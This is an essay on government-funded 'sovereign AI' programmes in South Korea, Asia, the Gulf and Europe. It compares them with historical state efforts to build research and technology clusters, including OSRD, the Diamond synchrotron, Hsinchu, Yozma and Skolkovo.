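The gap between the best and worst teams was 2.4 points in the experts' marks and 5 in the users', so a team could lose up to 7.4 points across the two. Officials said that Motif's model was technically excellent but less useful in practice. Rewarding practical usefulness is reasonable if the goal is a model for hospitals and government offices, but it makes less sense if the goal is to catch up with OpenAI.

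None of the teams seems to have been near the 95% target. In October Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the old version of the same index. Motif's August score was 85% of that, and the three surviving teams' scores were between 56% and 67% of it. The teams also had few chips. The government offered each of the three surviving teams six months of chip rental worth about 40 billion won (roughly $30 million), apparently enough for about 1,000 chips. DeepSeek used twice as many to train the model behind R1.

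### South Korea's second attempt

The Korean government now admits that its original target is out of date. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that the arrival of Claude Mythos changed officials' view of how quickly the leading models were improving. They will still choose two winners in February 2027. A month later, they plan to start a separate programme to build a frontier model with 4.7 trillion won of public money.

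The state will buy shares in the venture instead of giving grants, and participating companies must match its investment. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, describes the aim as competing with the leading Chinese open-weight models. The budget includes 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data. The chip funding comes to about $290,000 per chip, so it presumably also covers buildings, networks and power.

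This is nearly nine times the budget of the first competition. Matching private money would bring the total to about $7 billion, roughly what DeepSeek reportedly raised in 2026 but only about 6% of OpenAI's March funding round.

Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that South Korea needs both programmes. If the frontier model succeeds, he expects companies and public bodies to use it and ignore the winners of the first contest. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to state its goal, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". A two-year plan has to target the level that American and Chinese labs will reach in 2029, which nobody knows. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, says that the first programme will spread AI through industry and the public sector, while the second will deal with cybersecurity threats and hard scientific problems.

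### Japan, India and Singapore

Japan has spread its support among more companies. Since 2024 its trade ministry's GENIAC programme has subsidised the computing power that model developers rent. The recipients include Preferred Networks, an established AI company, and Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up that two former Google researchers founded with a partner. One of them, Llion Jones, co-wrote the transformer paper. Japanese newspapers reported in December 2025 that the ministry planned a larger effort, which would provide about 1 trillion yen (roughly $6.5 billion) over five years for a new company to train a very large national model.

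India concentrated on making AI chips cheap to rent. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with 103.7 billion rupees over five years. By late 2025 private suppliers had offered about 38,000 chips through the scheme, and a state subsidy had cut the rental price to about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. Stanford HAI counts only two state-backed AI supercomputers in all of South Asia, partly because it includes only publicly owned machines, while India subsidizes time on private ones.

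Sarvam AI, one of the companies the mission chose, received 4,096 Nvidia chips for six months. In February 2026 it presented two language models that it had trained from scratch. The larger has 105 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has more than 26 times as many. Sarvam designed its models for India's many languages, in which foreign models were often weaker.

The mission has spent much less than it promised. Its budget for the year to March 2026 was 20 billion rupees, but the government later cut its estimate to 8 billion. Delays in choosing projects are common in new programmes, and they make the announced sum a poor measure of how much help Indian developers have had.

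Singapore spends less on training and adapts models built elsewhere. Its SEA-LION models handle Indonesian, Thai, Vietnamese and other languages of the region. The early versions were trained locally from scratch, but later ones start from foreign open-weight models. Earlier releases of this kind used Meta's Llama, and one from November 2025 uses Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore controls the finished model and can run it on its own machines, but further improvements depend partly on what Alibaba releases.

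### Universities and American partners in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates had money and cheap energy but few researchers, so it started by founding the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi in 2019. The university hired its president, Eric Xing, from Carnegie Mellon. Another Abu Dhabi institute released the Falcon models, which were briefly among the best open-weight models in 2023.

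In 2025 the university opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley, which was probably a sensible way to hire people who would not move to Abu Dhabi. The move is also good evidence that the Bay Area is hard to replace, even for a government that can pay almost any salary.

The Gulf's largest projects are data centres. In May 2025 OpenAI and several other companies announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt site that the Abu Dhabi company G42 would build. Saudi Arabia set up the state-owned company Humain the same month, and Humain signed agreements with Nvidia, AMD and Amazon. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI has similar partnerships in Britain, Norway, India, South Korea and Argentina.

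The US government decides how fast these sites can grow. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, provided they met security requirements. Both companies had waited months for permission.

The Gulf states have also bought stakes in Californian AI companies. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX owns shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Humain invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before SpaceX bought the company. Singapore's state investment fund GIC helped lead Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. A 1% holding in Anthropic would be worth $17.5 billion at the company's first-day stock market valuation, about 40 times what Canada had promised its national AI strategy by 2021.

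Canada earned little from the important research it produced, while these funds can earn a great deal from research done elsewhere. But a small shareholder learns almost nothing about how to train a model and cannot stop the company from cutting off the shareholder's country. Returns also depend on choosing the right company, and a fund that had backed Element AI would have lost money.

### The dispute over sovereign AI

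Supporters of sovereign AI worry most about losing access. When the US government withdrew two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, foreign customers had no say. European officials often cite the case of the International Criminal Court. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that the court's chief prosecutor had lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions, although Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. The same year, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that French data would stay out of reach of American authorities.

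The other main argument is that a domestic model, even one that is a year behind, gives a government bargaining power. If a foreign supplier raises its price sharply, the government can switch to the domestic model instead of having to pay.

Critics reply that the sums are too small to buy this independence. The full €30 billion for gigafactories, about $34 billion at July's exchange rate, is about what Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon together spent on capital projects in an average month of 2025. The firm public commitment of €2 billion equals two days of that spending.

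Governments then divide the money to keep everyone content. EuroHPC JU expects its seven gigafactories to be in at least seven countries. A single site with all 600,000 chips could compete with the largest American ones. But few parliaments would pay for a data centre in another country, so a plan for one site might have raised much less money. A single site would also be hard to power from European grids.

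The criticism about American suppliers is the hardest to answer. Kyosovska and Renda found that the AI factories rely mostly on Nvidia, although Finland's LUMI uses chips from AMD, another American company. They say Europe's realistic choice is to "Buy American" now while gradually learning to "Build European". The Commission has signed letters of intent for the gigafactories with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, all headquartered in California.

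Still, depending on American models is much more dangerous when they are accessed over the internet than depending on American chips a country already owns. Within minutes, an American company can cut off a customer who uses its model this way, but it cannot take back chips already installed in Finland. Those chips will keep working for years even if the US government bans further sales. Owning American chips therefore protects a country against a sudden loss of access, but not against falling behind later.

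A government could get that kind of protection fairly cheaply by keeping copies of the best open-weight models and enough chips to run them for its hospitals, tax offices and armed forces. This would take thousands of chips, which Britain and several EU countries already have. But most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and some governments would not trust them with sensitive work. Those governments might reasonably pay more for a weaker model from Mistral or LG.

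Countries can also gain bargaining power by supplying something the Californian companies need. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory in Nvidia's AI chips, and the factories that make those chips need machines from ASML in the Netherlands. In September 2025 ASML became Mistral's largest shareholder by investing €1.3 billion, more than the EU has so far firmly committed to all seven gigafactories.

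## Whether governments can build research centres

Most AI programmes started by governments in Europe, Asia and the Gulf are too new to judge. But governments have been trying to build other kinds of research and technology centres since the 1940s, and economists have compared some of these centres with similar places that got less help. Public money has often strengthened places where skilled people already worked, but it has rarely created a centre without skilled people already there.

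### American war research

In 1941 the US government set up the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) to develop weapons and medicines for the Second World War. It spent more than $500 million on over 2,200 contracts with universities and companies. In today's money that is roughly $10 billion, less than a tenth of what OpenAI raised in March 2026. MIT received the most, about $117 million, mainly for radar. OSRD also paid for Frederick Terman's wartime laboratory at Harvard.

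*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) uses data on every invention funded by the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) to compare technology clusters that received more and less of its funding. The heavily funded clusters pulled ahead after the war and stayed ahead until at least the 1970s, with more technology start-ups and jobs. OSRD closed in 1947, so its contracts can't directly explain growth in the 1960s. Gross and Sampat think the clusters kept growing because inventors and companies gained from being near each other.

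OSRD chose whoever seemed most likely to deliver quickly and did not try to help struggling regions. Many of the same places also won military contracts during the Cold War. The study is therefore good evidence that a burst of public research can set off decades of growth, but weaker evidence that a government can choose where that growth happens.

### A particle accelerator near Oxford

The Diamond Light Source in Oxfordshire is a ring, 561 metres around, in which fast-moving electrons give off intense X-rays. Scientists use the X-rays to study things like proteins and new materials. It cost about £380 million. The Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, paid 14% and the state paid the rest.

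The government first planned to build Diamond at Daresbury, near Manchester, beside the older machine it would replace. Wellcome wanted it near Oxford, and the government agreed in March 2000, after an angry public dispute over how much research money went to the south of England. *My precious! The location and diffusion of scientific research* (Helmers and Overman, 2013) measures Diamond's effect by comparing the area near Oxford with Daresbury. Because Daresbury was nearly chosen, it shows roughly what might have happened near Oxford without the machine.

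*Where top science gets done*, a 2013 study by Helmers and Overman, estimates that the Diamond synchrotron led researchers within 25 kilometres to produce about 11% more papers between 2000 and 2010. The increase included papers that made no use of the synchrotron, and it came mainly from scientists who were new to research, not from established ones moving to Oxfordshire. The study found no such gain further away, although Diamond gave academics free use of the machine and helped British ones with travel costs.

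The comparison has a flaw, because Daresbury's old synchrotron closed in August 2008. Some of the gap between the two places may therefore come from losses near Manchester rather than gains near Oxford.

### Taiwan's Hsinchu park

In the 1970s Taiwan made cheap consumer electronics, and most of the engineers it sent to American universities stayed in the United States. The government set up a research institute, ITRI, and arranged to learn chip-making from the American company RCA. *The Silicon Valley-Hsinchu Connection* (Saxenian, 2001) describes how ITRI sent 40 young engineers to RCA for a year. They came back to run a pilot factory, and many later led Taiwanese chip companies.

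In 1980 Taiwan's government opened a science park at Hsinchu, close to ITRI and two engineering universities. State agencies opened offices in Silicon Valley to recruit Taiwanese engineers, and the park offered them good housing and a Chinese-American school. About 200 engineers and scientists a year returned to Taiwan in the early 1980s, and more than 1,000 a year in the early 1990s. By 1997 US-educated engineers had started 97 of the park's companies, almost half the total.

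These engineers came back once Taiwan had jobs that used their skills. One Taiwanese executive in California told Saxenian that if people like him had returned in the 1970s, they would have been "sweeping floors".

The state also shared its risks. When it founded the chip maker TSMC in 1987, it took a 49% stake, the Dutch company Philips took 27% and Taiwanese investors took 24%. The local investors were reluctant until the reputation of TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, a former Texas Instruments executive, persuaded them. TSMC made chips that other companies had designed, so it could work for Californian firms instead of competing with them.

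Hsinchu is a famous success, but no one can observe how Taiwan would have developed without it. Fukugawa and Chang (2025), in *Science Parks in Taiwan and Their Value-adding Contributions*, studied the narrower question of whether moving into a park helps a company. They followed listed companies from 2002 to 2023 and compared those that entered one of Taiwan's three main parks with similar ones that never did. Companies that moved in spent more on research, and their productivity rose by about 1.2%. For companies with fewer than 200 employees, the productivity gain was about 5.4%.

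The study leaves out companies that entered before 2002, including TSMC, so it measures what established parks add, not how Hsinchu became successful. The parks required companies to spend at least twice the manufacturing average on research, relative to their size, so some of the extra research spending may reflect that rule.

Taiwan's later parks have been less profitable than Hsinchu. Fukugawa and Chang cite official estimates that Hsinchu earns back roughly what it costs, while the southern park, which opened in the 1990s, recovers between 36% and 67% of its costs.

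### Israel's Yozma programme

In the early 1990s, Israel had plenty of engineers but few venture capital investors. Many immigrants arriving from the former Soviet Union at the time were scientists or engineers, and the state had supported company research since the late 1960s.

The government's first scheme, Inbal, guaranteed 70% of the money in venture funds listed on the stock exchange. This protected investors who chose badly but gave skilled ones little extra reason to take part, and the funds did poorly.

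Yozma, which began investing in 1993, rewarded success instead. The government provided $100 million, mostly for ten private funds, each of which had to include a foreign venture capital firm (OECD's *Benchmarking government support for venture capital*). The state put in up to 40% of each fund, to a maximum of $8 million, and the private partners had an option to buy the state's share (Globes' *Venture Capital and Diversified Funds*). The price was what the state had paid, plus interest. If an $8 million share grew to $20 million, the partners could buy it and keep most of the gain, but if the fund failed, they lost their own money too. The partners in eight of the ten funds bought the state out.

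*VC Policy*, a review of Yozma 15 years on, concludes that the programme triggered the growth of Israeli venture capital. In *Targeting venture capital*, Avnimelech and Teubal stress that the industry grew out of existing technology companies and research. They advise governments against centring a plan for a completely new technology sector on a venture capital scheme. The American technology boom of the 1990s also helped, and it is impossible to say how much venture capital Israel would have had without Yozma.

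The Israeli state has since returned to this kind of investing. Israel Innovation Authority's *Yozma Fund Deploys USD 450M to Strengthen Israeli Venture Capital Funds* describes a new Yozma Fund. It also reports a separate scheme that will put about $85 million into nine funds, which aim to raise $1 billion in total.

### Attempts with little effect

Terman tried to repeat Stanford's success elsewhere. In the 1960s companies in New Jersey, led by Bell Laboratories, asked him to plan a new technical university, and business leaders in Dallas later sought similar advice. The historians Stuart Leslie and Robert Kargon described in 1996 how both plans fell short, the New Jersey one partly because the companies would not cooperate. Terman had more success in South Korea, where he led a group that recommended a new graduate school of science. It opened in the early 1970s and became KAIST, one of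 the country's leading universities.

France began supporting about 100 local groups of firms in 1999. *The Economics of Clusters* (Duranton and colleagues, 2010) compared firms in these groups with similar firms outside them and found no clear effect on productivity, jobs or exports. The programme tended to choose firms in struggling industries and regions. It also gave most groups only tens of thousands of euros, so its failure is weak evidence against larger programmes. But the book also estimates that having 10% more workers from the same industry nearby raises a firm's productivity by only about half a per cent, so the potential gains from any such policy are small.

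The Harvard economist Josh Lerner describes many other disappointments in *Boulevard of Broken Dreams* (2009). Malaysia built a complex called BioValley for biotechnology companies, but so few came that people nicknamed it the "Valley of the BioGhosts". Canada gave savers tax credits for investing in venture funds sponsored by labour unions, but the funds earned poor returns and competed with private investors for the same companies. Lerner chose his cases to illustrate common mistakes, so they cannot show how often such programmes fail.

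Russia's Skolkovo, a technology centre outside Moscow, had far more money than the French groups. President Dmitry Medvedev launched it in 2010, and the government planned to spend about 125 billion roubles (then around $4 billion) on it by 2020. MIT helped set up its university, Skoltech. Skolkovo attracted many start-ups and Skoltech published good research, but the site never became a leading world centre. Investigators opened an embezzlement case in 2013. MIT ended its partnership with Skoltech the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

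Studies of science parks have had mixed results. Fukugawa and Chang report that early British studies found no significant effect on links with universities. They also cite a 2004 study which found that American research parks did not attract other laboratories to the area. Newer studies, which make better comparisons, more often find that parks help firms produce patents and work with universities. In China, parks have used their research money less efficiently since 2011, after a national boom in building them.

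### What the successes had in common

| Attempt | Skilled people at the start | Others who shared the cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American war contracts | Many | Few | More patents until at least the 1970s |
| Diamond | Many | Wellcome Trust, 14% | About 11% more papers nearby |
| Hsinchu | Some locally, many in the US | Philips and Taiwanese investors | A world centre of chip-making |
| Yozma | Many | Private partners, at least 60% of each fund | A venture capital industry |
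| French groups | Varied | Firms and local governments | No clear effect |
| Skolkovo | Many | Some large companies | No leading world centre |

All four successes began with skilled people, although Taiwan had to bring many of them home. Skolkovo also had skilled people, so having them is not enough. Scientists and investors also need to trust that the government won't seize their companies or cut them off from foreign partners.

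Private partners who risked their own money were important in Taiwan and Israel, where the aim was to build companies. They mattered much less to OSRD and Diamond, which paid for research that few investors would have funded. A government may therefore need such partners to build an AI company, but not to build a good public laboratory.

Long funding helped most of these programmes. TSMC was founded about 14 years after ITRI, and Diamond opened seven years after the government chose its site. OSRD lasted only six years, but the military kept paying for research after it closed. Yozma was also brief, but it followed more than two decades of research grants. With so few cases, it is easy to find conditions that fit them after the fact, so these conditions are more useful as warnings than as instructions.

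### Whether the conditions hold for AI

China, Britain, Canada and South Korea already have strong AI researchers. The Gulf states have few, which puts them roughly where Taiwan was in the 1970s, except that Taiwan had thousands of its own engineers in California whom it could recruit back.

Private investors will fund labs alongside governments, but mostly the labs that least need public money. Yozma worked because Israeli start-ups could not find investors. A lab with well-known founders can now raise $1 billion or more privately, so public money makes less difference to it. A lab that private investors have rejected may also be a poor choice for the state. The slow bidding for Europe's gigafactories suggests that investors will not share the cost of every public project.

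Cost is a harder problem. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024), Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. The roughly $395 million for South Korea's entire first model competition would pay for less than half of a $1 billion run. Labs also have to pay for the large amount of computing power they use on experiments before the final run.

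Diamond has served scientists for nearly 20 years, but a frontier model can fall behind within months. A government that pays for one training run must be ready to pay for a larger one next. Patient funding of the kind that worked in Taiwan is therefore enough at the frontier only if the budget also grows very quickly.

Public computers may also attract fewer people than Diamond did, because many of Diamond's users travel there with their samples, while AI researchers can work remotely.

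Governments can still afford important AI research that needs less computing power. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors over a few weeks, which many public computing centres could match today. Governments could also follow TSMC's example by taking on one part of an industry and trying to do it better than anyone else, instead of trying to copy a whole Californian company.

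### Building on existing strengths

A country that has to specialise needs to know which parts of AI it could become good at. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, studied this using 494,311 AI papers from 1990 to 2021. They used a program to sort the papers into 150 topics by the words in their titles and abstracts. They treated two topics as close if the same people tend to write about both, because those people could carry skills from one to the other.

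A country specialises in a topic if

(topic's share of the country's AI papers) ÷ (topic's share of the world's AI papers) > 1

If 6% of Japan's AI papers were about mobile robots, compared with 3% worldwide, Japan would score 2. The score does not measure the quality of the papers, and a large country can publish the most papers on a topic without specialising in it.

By this measure, the United States specialised in a wide range of topics, especially language and robotics. China specialised in computer vision and older statistical methods, Japan in robotics and manufacturing, and France mainly in mathematical topics.

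For each topic, the researchers then calculated

density = closeness to topics the country already specialises in ÷ closeness to all other topics

Suppose a topic has only three neighbours, with closeness scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a country specialises only in the first. The topic's density for that country is 0.6. Countries were more likely to gain a specialisation in a topic during the following decade if its density was high.

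Zhou and colleagues also scored each paper on how well its topics matched its country's strengths. Papers scoring about 0.6 were four times as likely as those scoring about 0.1 to be among the most-cited 5% of their year. The link remained after the researchers accounted for the number of authors, foreign and company co-authors, the year and the field. But their model explained little of the difference between highly cited papers and the rest.

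These results don't show that building on existing strengths causes success, because the researchers measured how close topics are using papers from the whole period. If many vision researchers moved into a new topic in the 2010s, their moves would make vision and the new topic look close, and the study would then use that closeness to predict the same moves.

Another problem with the citation result is that the model does not account for differences between countries. The United States specialises in many topics, so its papers will tend to fit its strengths well. They may also attract more citations because American universities are rich and well known. Comparing papers only with others from the same country would help to separate these explanations.

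The data end before ChatGPT and leave out most unpublished work at frontier labs. China's strength in these papers was in vision rather than language, yet by 2025 it had several of the world's leading language models. Moving from vision to language may have been a small step, since both fields now use many of the same methods. A ministry could reasonably use the map to find promising topics close to its current strengths, but it shouldn't refuse to fund a topic just because the map shows it as distant. Zhou and colleagues recommend leaving room for curiosity-driven research.

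### Total output or a wider spread

Even if governments can build new centres, doing so may reduce the total amount of research. Moretti estimated that spreading inventors evenly would cut American patents by about 11%, though this estimate is now in doubt.

In Gaspar and Osawa's model, once trade between two regions is easy enough, researchers cluster or spread out, whichever makes the best technology improve fastest. A government that moved them would therefore slow progress in this model. But the model doesn't account for one region refusing to share its technology with the other.

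Concentration may also narrow the range of ideas. Zhou and colleagues found that AI papers became more evenly spread across topics until about 2012, then clustered in fewer topics as deep learning took over. Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos found that companies worked on a narrower range of AI topics than universities did. Neither result proves that geography is the cause, and researchers may have dropped other methods because deep learning worked better. But if the next good idea is as unfashionable as neural networks were in 2004, there may be no centre like Toronto left to work on it.

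Most governments are also not trying to maximise the world's total research output. If moving a lab from San Francisco to Lyon cut the world's AI research by 1% but gave France a supplier that no American president could cut off, the French government might think the move worthwhile.

Governments face a similar choice within their own countries. Building the Diamond synchrotron near Oxford strengthened a region already strong in science, and people in the north of England had good reason to object. A small country that wants one serious AI centre may have to disappoint people in most of its cities.

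### Spreading AI across American cities

In the United States, this argument is about California and the other states. In *Building AI cities*, Muro, Jacobs and Liu (2023) reported that the Bay Area had about a quarter of the country's AI conference papers, patents and AI companies. Together with the next 13 metropolitan areas, it had about two thirds of AI activity. They wanted the federal government to spread research money, computing power and training more widely.

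Muro and colleagues are unconvinced by two arguments for doing nothing: that concentration may be the most productive arrangement, and that AI activity is likely to spread at least partly without help. They argue that concentration raises house prices in the leading cities, draws skilled people away from other cities and may limit the kinds of AI that companies build. They also expect good new uses of AI to come from places with experience in an industry, such as farming or transport. This is similar to the idea behind the AI research space, applied to cities.

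The National Science Foundation's AI research institutes were already one model for this policy. Since 2020 the foundation had committed nearly $500 million to 19 institutes with links to 37 states, and each received $4 million to $5 million a year. At late-2026 prices, $5 million would rent about 80 of Nvidia's B300 chips for a year. An institute with that budget can train students and develop local uses of AI, but it cannot compete with OpenAI.

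Muro and colleagues also supported a National AI Research Resource, which would cost an estimated $2.6 billion over six years and give researchers computing power and data. A pilot began in January 2024, partly using computing time that technology companies donated. Shared computing could help a researcher stay in Ohio, but it would be just as useful to one at Stanford unless the programme reserved time for researchers elsewhere.

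Research by Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley on the space race of the 1960s has been cited as evidence that regional spending works. It estimated the return to society from public research at over 20%. Their later, more cautious version found that NASA's spending increased manufacturing in the places that received it, but by about as much as other kinds of government spending would have.

Congress authorised $10 billion for regional technology hubs in 2022 but provided only a small part of it. In July 2024 the Commerce Department awarded $504 million to 12 hubs, an average of $42 million each, for fields that included batteries and biotechnology as well as AI. It chose six more hubs in January 2025 to receive another $210 million. In May, under a new president, it cancelled those awards and said it would rerun the competition.
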